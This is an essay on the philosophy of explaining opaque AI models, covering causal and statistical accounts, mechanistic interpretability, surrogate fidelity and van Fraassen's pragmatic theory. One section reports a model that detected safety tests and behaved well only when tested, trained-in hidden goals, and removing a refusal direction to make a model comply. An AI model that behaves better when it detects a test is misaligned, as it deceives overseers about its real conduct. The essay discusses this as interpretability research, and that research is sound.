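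The statistical account is also hard to reconcile with the indefeasibility thesis. Adding a premise to a deduction does not weaken its conclusion, but adding a fact to a statistical argument can make its conclusion less probable. Erasmus and colleagues respond that the result is a poorer explanation but still an explanation. Earlier in the paper, however, they hold that a statistical explanation succeeds only if it makes the outcome more probable, and that the mutation could not explain the cancer if it made cancer less likely. By that standard, adding facts can make a successful explanation fail.

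### Causes and mechanisms

The other two accounts are causal. Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by placing it among the processes that carry physical changes through space and time, and the interactions in which those processes alter one another. For example, noise-cancelling headphones work because they produce the reverse of the incoming sound wave, and the two waves interfere. Erasmus and colleagues treat the mammogram's passage through the classifier's layers as a causal process, and the signals between neurons as interactions.

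The new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, explain a phenomenon by listing the entities involved and the activities that lead without gaps from a starting condition to a final one. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, beginning when a ribosome binds to messenger RNA and ending when it releases the finished protein. In the classifier, the entities are neurons and layers, and their activity is signalling. The process starts with an image and a configured network and ends with a class. Erasmus and colleagues could continue down to the computer's circuits, but they stop at neurons because mechanists normally stop at the level a field treats as basic.

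Páez thinks this causal language is only an analogy, because the signals between neurons are numbers and a calculation is not a physical process. Causation does occur in the computer's circuits, but he thinks nobody could match the electrical events to the mathematical steps. He also cites Durán's point that each run of a program may use different physical parts of the machine.

The numbers in a textbook calculation cause nothing, but the hospital network's weights are stored in a computer's memory, and changing one can change the output. Similarly, changing an entry in a spreadsheet changes the total, whichever memory cells hold the entry. Durán's observation is a good reason not to explain the total by naming memory cells, but it does not show that the entry made no difference. The circuits match the calculation because engineers design computers to maintain that match.

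Páez's objection therefore succeeds against a literal reading of Salmon's account, which requires a physical mark or quantity to pass along the process. It does not apply to accounts on which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. James Woodward developed the best-known account of this kind, and Páez remarks that it would have suited networks better. Erasmus and colleagues did not use it because they think it has pragmatic elements, such as Woodward's interest in explanations that are deeper or more satisfying, and they do not want such elements to affect whether something is explainable.

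An interventionist can make a true and selective claim about the classifier that does not appear in the complete list of its weights. If covering one patch of the mammogram changes the class from "dense" to "scattered" and covering the others makes no difference, then that patch mattered to the result.

### What Páez says about randomness

In 2019 Páez described deep neural networks as "stochastic (non-deterministic)". In the later chapter he writes that a trained model "does not behave stochastically". He uses this against the statistical account because he thinks a model that isn't stochastic leaves no room for a statistical explanation based on its parameters. The later description is the accurate one for a network like the bank's.

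He is not consistent about this. In the same chapter, he suggests that a bank's model might give different predictions for the same inputs, and adds in a footnote that deterministic models are unsuitable for most real uses. He may mean that a given set of features does not guarantee a correct prediction, or that retraining on those features could produce a different network. Both are true, but neither makes the finished network random. Some systems do add randomness when they run, and language models usually do so when they select each word. Even then, a developer can record the random numbers and reproduce the output.

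### Short explanations that are still true

Páez has not shown that a true explanation of a network is impossible, but he can still object that the one Erasmus and colleagues offer is useless to nearly everyone. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*. The complete specification of a model and its training data might fully explain a decision, but no person could comprehend it, and any explanation a person can follow will be only approximately correct.

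An explanation can leave things out without getting anything wrong, so the last part of this is too strong. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they give an example that introduces nothing false. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, $h(x) = |x|$. For positive numbers it returns its input, so $f(x) = x$ describes it more simply and, within that range, exactly.

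Something similar holds for many real networks. Suppose the fixed function in each neuron of the bank's network leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, as a common choice called ReLU does. For all applications close enough to the refused applicant's, the total $z$ that the network converts into its final score is then a plain weighted sum of the twenty facts:

$$z(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{20} k_i x_i$$

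The developer can calculate each $k_i$ from the network's weights, and the result is exactly true of the network. But the formula can change as soon as any of the 200 neurons switches between zero and a positive value, which might happen if the applicant paid off a few hundred euros of debt. The developer can therefore give him either an exact account that covers only very small changes or a rougher account of changes he might actually make.

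### What researchers have found inside networks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for explanations of a network's internal calculation that are true and short enough to follow. Philosophers have begun to defend the approach. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object that other explainable AI (XAI) research divides the problem into pieces and so fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to make it safe. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats neurons, layers and circuits (groups of connected neurons that perform a task together) as parts of the mechanism behind a decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and argue that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract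 and understand. They require such explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published around the beginning of December 2025, describes a result with practical consequences. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers intend. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it behaved well when it detected one.

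Anthropic's researchers then altered the model's internal activations, the values its neurons take as it processes text. They used a steering vector, which is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some property of the text or the model's behaviour. They found theirs by comparing the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts. In the simplest form of the method, the researcher takes the difference between the two sets of activations, $v$, and subtracts some multiple of it from the activations $h$ while the model runs:

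$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8% when the direction for test detection was weakened in this way.

The intervention checks whether the model's detection of tests was keeping its rate of misbehavior down. If it was, weakening the detection should raise the rate, and it did. But changing the activations might also damage the model in some other way that makes it misbehave. Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Researchers can check for them by subtracting random directions of the same size and seeing whether the rate rises as much.

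Even if the result passes every such check, it explains little of what happens inside the model. The vector only partly suppressed the model's detection of tests, so the true rate may be higher than 8%. The result also doesn't show how the model detects a test, or what happens between detection and good behaviour. The team describes its own understanding as highly incomplete, and does not count the project as mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, because the main result was an application.

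However, it does provide a short and probably true explanation of an opaque model's behaviour, which Páez thought was unavailable. The explanation is that the model scored 0% at least partly because it detected that it was being tested, and finding this out did not require decomposing the whole network.

More ambitious attempts to explain a network by looking inside it have met several obstacles. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable the part they are studying. The output may then hardly change even though the disabled part normally helps produce it, which can mislead researchers about what causes the output. Another obstacle is that the descriptions researchers extract are approximate. Much of the field's effort has gone into sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small selection of features.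 The rebuilt activations differ noticeably from the originals, and one research team sees no sign that this error will disappear. Looking inside a network therefore does not guarantee a literally true description of it.

Stein (2026), in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, argues that the field's central examples do not provide such explanations. A mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts, identifies what each part does and shows how they produce the behaviour together. Stein argues that there is evidence against the view that networks can be divided in this way. Erasmus and colleagues had dismissed this worry because one can always describe a network as neurons that send signals. That description is true, but it leaves out what each neuron is for. If Stein is right, results like the one about Sonnet 4.5 may still be true causal explanations,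 but they are not mechanistic ones.

### Judging the research by its use

Hopes for a complete account have faded in some parts of the field. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that researchers would have something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. The following month, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argued that the whole field had failed to give any insight into how AI systems behave. This overstates the case, since the Google DeepMind team lists several discoveries, including signs that language models plan ahead and that they represent which people and things they can recall facts about. But Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has also lowered his expectations. He thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to a 2025 interview with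 him.

The team now proposes to judge interpretability research by how much it helps with practical tasks. It chooses tasks that researchers can measure today as proxies for a more distant goal, such as ensuring that future models behave the same way whether or not someone is testing them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

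The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it studied for much of 2024. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features could be trusted, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. The team learned more by trying to use the features. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The features were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they wanted to study, simpler methods usually worked better. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector from one pair of prompts.

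*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to measuring progress this way. It describes the older research as a long-term bet that understanding networks will bring benefits nobody can specify in advance. A task chosen beforehand cannot measure such benefits. The team does let researchers explore out of curiosity before they look for a task to check what they have found, but it limits this period, to about two weeks in its own case, which is very little time for such benefits to appear.

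An explanation can also be useful without being true. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it is about to lie. The detector could score perfectly on a test made up of such cases while missing every subtler deception, so the score would not prove that it detects lying in general. Steering has a similar weakness, because a vector may stop a behaviour for reasons its makers have misidentified.

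Some tasks test more directly whether an explanation is true. In one experiment the team describes, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tried to discover it. The first group knew the goal, so they could check the second group's answer. The team also counts a successful prediction as a practical result. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The bank's developer could test her own network this way. If she thought a group of neurons tracked financial strain, she could predict which applicants' scores would rise when she switched those neurons off, and by how much. Correct predictions for hundreds of new applicants would be good evidence that she was right about what the neurons do.

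## How closely a simple stand-in must match the model

To build a surrogate, the bank's developer runs the network $f$ on many applications, fits a simple model $g$ to the outputs, and checks how often the two agree on other applications. Engineers also use "surrogate" for models that imitate slow simulations to save computing time, and these can be as opaque as the bank's network. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) survey such models in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*.

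### Growing a tree from a network's outputs

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, describe a way to extract a decision tree from any model they can run. For the loan network it would go roughly like this:

1. Estimate from past applications how the twenty facts are distributed.
2. Start with a tree that has no questions and gives everyone the network's most common verdict.
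3. Invent new applications that fit the distribution, run them through the network, and add the yes-or-no question that best separates refusals from approvals.
4. Repeat step 3 further down the tree, inventing only applications that satisfy the conditions leading to each branch, until the tree reaches the size the developer wants.

The developer needs invented applications because there are too few real ones of some kinds. The bank might have 10,000 records but only a dozen from people under 25 with large debts and no missed payments. A question fitted to a dozen cases could easily reflect chance, so she can invent a thousand more such people and see what the network does with them. Some of these people may be impossible, however, because the method treats the inputs as unrelated within each cluster of similar cases. It might produce a 22-year-old who has spent fifteen years in the same job.

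Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the tree and the network give the same output:

$$F = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[g(x) = f(x)]$$

Here $X_{\text{test}}$ is a set of applications that the developer held out when building the tree, and the bracketed term is 1 for each agreement and 0 for each disagreement. If she wants the surrogate to reproduce scores instead of verdicts, she can use the average squared difference between the two sets of scores.

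Fidelity measures agreement with the network, not with the record of who repaid their loans, and the network may be wrong. Bastani and colleagues extracted the diabetes tree, which Páez discusses, from a model with an F1 score of 0.24. F1 scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. Only about 12% of the patients had diabetes, which makes a high score harder to get, but 0.24 is still poor. A patient who follows the tree may learn how to change the model's classification of him without learning much about his risk of diabetes.

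A surrogate can also match a good model closely but lose the accuracy that made it good. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely approximated a network's outputs but predicted the real quantities less accurately than the network did. Some did worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. Suppose the bank's network catches 30 more defaulters per 1,000 applicants than a simple formula does. A surrogate could agree with the network on the other 970 applicants and miss those 30.

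### LIME's formula and the missing user

A surrogate has to match the model, and people have to be able to read it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, put both demands into one formula:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$G$ is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, and $x$ is the application that needs explaining. LIME's explanation, $\xi(x)$, is the member of $G$ with the smallest total of two penalties.

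The first penalty, $\mathcal{L}$, is for mismatch with the network near $x$. LIME makes altered copies $z$ of the application and adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$z'$ stands for the same copy described in terms a person can read. If the input were a letter, $z'$ might record which words the copy contains, whatever numerical code the network uses for them. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ makes nearby copies count for more. $D$ is the distance between a copy and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of about 0.37, and one twice as far away has a weight of about 0.02.

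Someone has to choose $\sigma$, and the right choice depends on how large a change the applicant might make.

The second penalty, $\Omega$, is for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features with non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used an all-or-nothing version, which is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite if it uses more. They suggested $K$ could be "as big as the user can handle", but kept it constant in their experiments.

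$\Omega$ is the only term in the formula that represents the person who will read the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, while lay people may prefer a few weighted features. But counting features is a crude way to represent a reader, because a loan officer might follow eight familiar facts more easily than three unfamiliar financial ratios.

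*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a similar formula in which the developer multiplies the complexity penalty by a number $\lambda$, which sets how much fidelity she will give up for a simpler surrogate. She cannot work out $\lambda$ by studying the network, because it depends on what her readers can follow and what they need.

### An auditor and a borderline applicant

Suppose the developer's tree agrees with the network on 920 of 1,000 new applications, a fidelity of 0.92. On the 100 applications that the network scored between 0.40 and 0.60, the tree agrees on only 60. It agrees on 860 of the other 900, or about 96%. Half of its 80 disagreements therefore fall on a tenth of the applications.

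Errors tend to occur near the cut-off because a tree classifies everyone on the same branch the same way. If the network's scores on a branch run from 0.45 to 0.55, the tree must misclassify some of those people.

An auditor who wants to know the bank's general lending policy could learn a lot from this tree. The refused applicant scored 0.41, so he is one of the 100, and for people like him the tree does little better than chance. A surrogate fitted around his own application would serve him better, even if it were useless for everyone else.

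Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if fidelity is perfect, but a surrogate with high average fidelity can still fail in some regions. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends that developers flag such regions, and that anyone using local surrogates report the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable.

Average fidelity can also mislead the auditor. If another bank refused only 80 of every 1,000 applicants, a tree that approved everybody would have a fidelity of 0.92 but contain no information about why anyone was refused. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating XAI, includes the remedy of calculating fidelity separately for each class of output. The tree would then score 1 for approvals and 0 for refusals.

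### When a less faithful tree is better

People also make mistakes when they use a tree. Let $F$ be its fidelity and $c$ the chance that a user applies it correctly. Suppose there are only two possible outputs and the user's errors are independent of the tree's. She then predicts the network's output correctly if she and the tree are both right, or if both are wrong and the errors cancel:

$$P = Fc + (1-F)(1-c)$$

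Say a small tree has a fidelity of 0.85 and loan officers apply it correctly 90% of the time. A large tree has a fidelity of 0.97, but the loan officers have trouble following it, so they apply it correctly only 60% of the time.

| | Fidelity $F$ | Correct use $c$ | Correct predictions $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Large tree | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The loan officers predict the network much better with the small tree, even though it is less faithful. Making the large tree perfectly faithful would hardly help, because $P$ would only rise to 0.60. They would need to apply the large tree correctly about 80% of the time for it to match the small one. The developer might apply either tree correctly 98% of the time, in which case she would do better with the large one, with $P$ at about 0.95 compared with 0.84 for the small one.

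The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, since a case the tree gets wrong may also confuse its reader. But the small tree ranks higher however the errors overlap, because loan officers predict correctly at least 75% of the time with it and at most 63% of the time with the large one.

The calculation treats understanding as successful prediction, which is a lenient standard. In a few cases the user gets the right answer by misreading a branch that was wrong, which isn't understanding. The values of $c$ are also invented, and real ones have to come from experiments on users.

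### True enough for what?

If a surrogate need not match the network exactly, someone has to decide how much mismatch is acceptable. Catherine Elgin argues that an idealised scientific model has to be "true enough" of what it represents, and that whether it is depends on the context. Jonathan Kvanvig, by contrast, says that idealised models provide understanding only in an honorific sense. The tree in the loan example, with a fidelity of 0.92, is true enough in Elgin's sense for the auditor's purpose but not for the applicant's. But almost any surrogate could be called true enough unless someone states which cases matter and which errors are tolerable.

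Angela Potochnik, another philosopher of science, gives falsehood a more active role. According to Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she holds that an idealisation misrepresents its target and that the falsehood itself contributes something. The usual model of a gas assumes that molecules are infinitely small and never collide, which makes it easier to see how pressure depends on volume. The tree's false assumption is that everyone on a branch gets the same verdict. Without it, a reader would have to go back to looking at applicants one by one.

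Páez draws on both philosophers in his 2024 paper, where he compares small surrogates to toy models, which are very simple and highly idealised scientific models. One example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people move around a checkerboard according to how many of their neighbours are like them. Páez concludes that surrogates fit neither of the usual kinds of idealisation.

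Scientists use a Galilean idealisation when the full problem is too hard to calculate, and hope to remove it when they have better mathematics or faster computers. But the bank can already calculate the network's output exactly. The tree is simple because its readers can understand only a limited amount of detail, and if the developer removed every simplification, she would be left with the network again.

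An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the factors that make a difference. Páez thinks this can't describe surrogates, because the methods for building them can produce many different ones that are equally accurate, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. One tree might use debts and missed payments, while another might use savings and years in the current job. He concludes that no comparison of a surrogate with its target can account for the surrogate's value, and that one also has to consider who uses it and for what.

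His conclusion about users is sensible, but the Rashomon effect supports it less well than he thinks. He says there is no known ground truth that surrogates must respond to, but a surrogate's ground truth is the network, which the developer can query as often as she likes. If two trees agree on all past applications but use different inputs, she can invent an applicant on whom they disagree, such as someone with high debts and large savings, and run the network on that applicant. She may never narrow the choice to one tree, but she can rule out many. Scientists who study the economy or the climate have far fewer chances to run such tests.

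Páez holds that a surrogate succeeds only if it approximates the network's performance "to a reasonable degree" and its makers test whether users can interpret it. He does not say what degree is reasonable, and the example of the auditor and the applicant suggests that no single figure could be reasonable in every case.

### The network as a toy model

Páez's toy models are models of other models. Sullivan argues that AI models used in science are themselves toy models of the world. Neural networks are not simple, as toy models are, but she groups them together because networks idealise heavily and raise the same puzzle as Schelling's checkerboard, which resembles no real city even though people seem to learn something about segregation from it.

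One solution to the puzzle is that a model represents its target if it comes with a key for turning facts about the model into true claims about the target. On Schelling's board, segregation is inevitable. The key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have a mild preference for similar neighbours is susceptible to segregation. Sullivan applies the same idea to a network that detects skin cancer. Its developers shrank every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, which made the inputs look less like real moles, but this does no harm if people know how to translate facts about the network into claims about moles. The network's classification of one mole then supports the cautious claim that certain patterns of pigment may indicate melanoma.

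Many philosophers are less hopeful. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, review arguments that networks outside neuroscience do not explicitly represent the quantities they are about, and that they find correlations, whereas explanation requires causes. In one of their examples, a network trained to imitate part of a climate model failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer than in its training data. Sullivan could call this an idealisation failure, and she accepts that without outside evidence a network usually shows only how something could happen.

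The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a surrogate to learn about borrowers as well as about the network. High fidelity to the network does not justify conclusions about borrowers. On Sullivan's account, someone who draws them is using one idealised model to interpret another, and each can fail on its own.

### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that banks, courts and hospitals should use models people can read from the start. She writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because if a surrogate matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people cannot trust it and therefore cannot trust the black box either.

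The 90% argument is weaker than it looks, because the bank can run both models on any applicant it has judged and see whether they agree. If the tree approves someone the network refused, the loan officer knows not to use the tree to explain the refusal. The tree's errors stay hidden only in cases that nobody has run through the network, such as the same application with half the debts, and the loan officer can run that one too.

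A simple stand-in can also, in principle, agree with the model completely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite sample from functional equivalence, where the two models give the same output for every input in the relevant domain. But this possibility supports Rudin's argument more than it weakens it, because a bank with a readable, equivalent tree would have little reason to keep the network.

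Her more serious objection is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different information. She uses the example of COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a program that doesn't use race. She thinks COMPAS may be such a program. She proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

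This also counts against Bastani and colleagues' claim that a tree which approximates a model well mirrors its computation, since the tree may mirror only the results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether researchers can learn about a closed language model by studying an open one, whose weights are public. It similarly finds that two models can make matching predictions even when the same parts of the input affect them to different degrees. It advises researchers to check a surrogate at the level they intend to analyse, so someone who wants to know which parts of the input mattered should not rely on a test of whether the outputs agree.

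Páez quotes Rudin to show that surrogates are false, but thinks they can be true enough to provide understanding. This answers the objection that surrogates match the model imperfectly, but not the objection that they can give the wrong reasons for its decisions. A surrogate that wrongly attributes decisions to race may be true enough for someone who only wants to predict the scores, but not for a judge or an auditor who is looking for discrimination. So by Páez's own standard, Rudin is right about some of the most important uses of surrogates.

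Whether people can avoid the problem by building readable models depends on how much accuracy they would lose. Bastani and colleagues say the loss is often real. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for data that consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. A list of three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped her team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

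The bank's network takes twenty meaningful facts as inputs, so it is the kind of model Rudin thinks people can replace. The developer should try a readable model first and keep the network only if it is clearly more accurate. Rudin's case is harder to make for images and text, where the raw inputs mean little on their own, although she thinks some interpretability is possible there too. Her advice is also little help to people who did not choose the model. A refused applicant cannot make the bank replace its network, and ProPublica's reporters could not make the courts replace COMPAS. A surrogate may be the only tool outsiders have, so it is more important to test whether it relies on the right inputs.

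### When two devices disagree

Explanation methods often give different accounts of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. One described a refused loan for which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

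The data scientists did not mind if the devices gave different numbers, since the numbers measure different things. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of features that two devices both put in their top $k$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{k}$$

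If LIME's top three features for the refused applicant were debts, missed payments and income, and SHAP's were missed payments, debts and years in his job, their feature agreement would be 2/3. Their rank agreement, which counts only features in the same position in both lists, would be zero.

Krishna and colleagues compared six devices on several kinds of data. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants using twenty features, much like the bank's. The devices disagreed more on it than on the COMPAS data, which had only seven features. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of devices had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, while devices that rated single pixels hardly agreed at all.

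In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of the conflicts may not be real. Suppose a bank scored applicants with a weighted sum in which each extra 1,000 euros of income adds 0.01. One applicant earns 30,000 euros, while the average applicant earns 40,000. A linear surrogate fitted to the raw figures gives income a weight of +0.01, because more income would raise her score. SHAP gives it −0.10, because her income puts her score 0.10 below the average applicant's. Both values are correct even though their signs differ. Krishna and colleagues found disagreement even for logistic regression, a model with one readable weight for each feature, so opaque calculations cannot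 be the only cause of disagreement.

They also found that disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks, and suggest that the devices may be wrong in different ways when a model is hard to approximate. A loan officer has to ask a more exact question than "did bankruptcy matter?" to find out which kind of conflict she faces. If she wants to know whether the applicant would have passed without the bankruptcy, she can remove it from the application and run the network again.

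*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes another approach, training the model itself so that the devices disagree less about it. The resulting model may be easier to describe, which Rudin would welcome. However, two devices can agree and both be wrong, so greater agreement does not prove greater fidelity.

### Running the same device twice

LIME alters the input at random, so a second run on the same input may produce different weights. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures this by repeating the sampling many times and comparing the resulting explanations. It counts the method as more stable when the explanations are more alike.

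Trees have the same problem. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from their diabetes model and compared them question by question. On average, 52% of the questions matched when they used 2,000 invented patients for each branch, and 67% matched when they used 20,000. Even with the larger sample, a patient might get a different explanation from another tree.

More faithful surrogates are often no more stable. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) measured both properties for linear surrogates on several datasets, redrawing the sample 50 times in each of 20 repetitions. For California house prices, fidelity was moderate and the weights were the least stable of all. For concrete strength, fidelity was also only moderate, but the weights hardly changed. A regulator who fitted a surrogate as stable as the concrete one to the bank's network could get the same answer every week, yet it might be wrong about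 the same applicants each time.

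## How the audience and the question decide what explains

An auditor and a refused applicant may need different surrogates of the same network because they ask different questions about it. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, from his book *The Scientific Image*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) builds such differences into his account by defining an explanation as an answer to a why-question. On this view, a list of facts about the bank's network explains something only if it answers a question that somebody has asked.

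### Topic, contrast and relevance

In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question $Q$ has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P, X, R \rangle$$

The topic $P$ is the statement that the questioner wants explained. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes $P$, and the questioner assumes that $P$ is the only true one. The relevance relation $R$ determines what sort of fact would count as a reason. People usually state only the topic, so their listeners have to work out $X$ and $R$ from the context.

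Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. His hunger explains only the second, because the two questions have different contrast classes. The relevance relation can change too. Someone who asks why blood circulates through the body may want a mechanism, in which case the answer is that the heart pumps it, or a purpose, in which case the answer is that it carries oxygen to the tissues.

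A direct answer has the form "$P$ in contrast to the rest of $X$ because $A$". It is correct if $P$ and $A$ are true, everything else in $X$ is false, and $A$ bears the relation $R$ to $P$ and $X$. For van Fraassen, "because" means only that $A$ is relevant in this way.

The applicant, the loan officer and the developer could all ask, "Why did the bank refuse this loan?" Suppose the officer has just approved another customer with the same income and debts, and the developer has noticed that last year's version of the network would have approved the applicant.

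| Who asks | Contrast | What counts as a reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The bank approved him | Things he can change before he applies again | His debts are 4,000 euros too high |
| Loan officer | The bank refused the other customer | Facts about borrowers that lenders recognise | He has missed payments and she has not |
| Developer | Last year's network refuses him | Events in the network's training | The new training data contain more defaulters like him |

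All three answers can be true, but they are not interchangeable. The applicant cannot undo his missed payments. Knowing his debts does not help the loan officer, since the other customer owes just as much. Neither fact helps the developer understand why the two versions of the network disagree.

In the chapter after *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* in the same book, van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson that shows how such people's approaches differ. Someone dies in a road accident. A doctor gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner takes the brakes as they were and considers what would have happened with a clear view, while the carriage-builder considers better brakes at the same overgrown bend. Similarly, the applicant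 takes the network as it is and wonders about a different application, while the developer wonders about using a different network on the same application.

Some why-questions call for a correction instead of an answer. If the applicant asks why the bank refused him and not his brother, when it refused them both, the loan officer should tell him so. Van Fraassen says that a why-question arises only if the accepted background knowledge implies that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. That knowledge must also not rule out a relevant reason. If the applicant asks what motive the network had for refusing him, his question fails this second condition, because the network has no motives.

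Most explanation methods check none of this. SHAP would divide the applicant's shortfall among his inputs even if his question was based on a mistake, and he might think the result explains why the bank preferred his brother.

### What makes one answer better than another

Van Fraassen treats the quality of an answer as a separate matter, and is less confident about this part of his theory. He proposes judging an answer by how probable it is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other possible answers.

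An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. In one of his examples, the topic and its nine rivals each start with a probability of 0.099. The answer reduces the topic's probability to 0.090 but reduces the rivals' much further, so the topic is now more probable than any of them.

To apply this test, people have to ignore some of what they know. The loan officer knows that the bank refused the applicant, so for her the probability of the refusal is 1 whatever his debts are. She has to set that fact aside before she can judge whether his debts favoured a refusal. Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor earlier writers can say much about which facts to set aside. The problem is less serious for the bank's network, because the developer can change the debt figure and run the network again.

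One answer can also make another irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men, although each department admitted both at about the same rate. Women tended to apply to more selective departments. If Janet applied to study history and was rejected, her choice of department is a much better answer to why she was rejected than her sex is.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose it refuses 40% of applicants from the east of a city and 20% of those from the west. Among people whose debts are above 40% of income, it refuses 70% on both sides, and among everyone else it refuses 10% on both sides. The overall rates differ because half of the eastern applicants have debts that high, compared with a sixth of the western ones. If $D$ stands for high debts, $E$ for an eastern address and $P$ for a refusal, then

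$$\Pr(P \mid D \wedge E) = \Pr(P \mid D)$$

In such cases, philosophers say that $D$ screens off $E$ from $P$, because someone who already knows about the debts learns nothing more about the refusal from the address. A regulator might still ask why people in the east owe more, or whether the bank should give debts so much weight, but those are new questions with their own contrasts.

### Explaining as an act

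By van Fraassen's tests, an answer can be excellent even if the person who asked cannot follow it. Peter Achinstein, by contrast, made understanding part of his definition. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he defined an explanation as the product of an act of explaining, in which a person says something intending to make a matter understandable. She must also believe that what she says correctly answers the question, and intend her audience to come to know that it does.

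Suppose the loan officer hands the applicant a printout of all 12,301 weights and constants to get rid of him. The information is true, but she has not explained anything, because she did not intend him to understand. If she carefully describes the effect of his debts and he is too upset to take it in, she has explained the refusal, but unsuccessfully. A SHAP chart has no intentions, so on this account it explains nothing until somebody uses it to make the refusal understandable to someone else.

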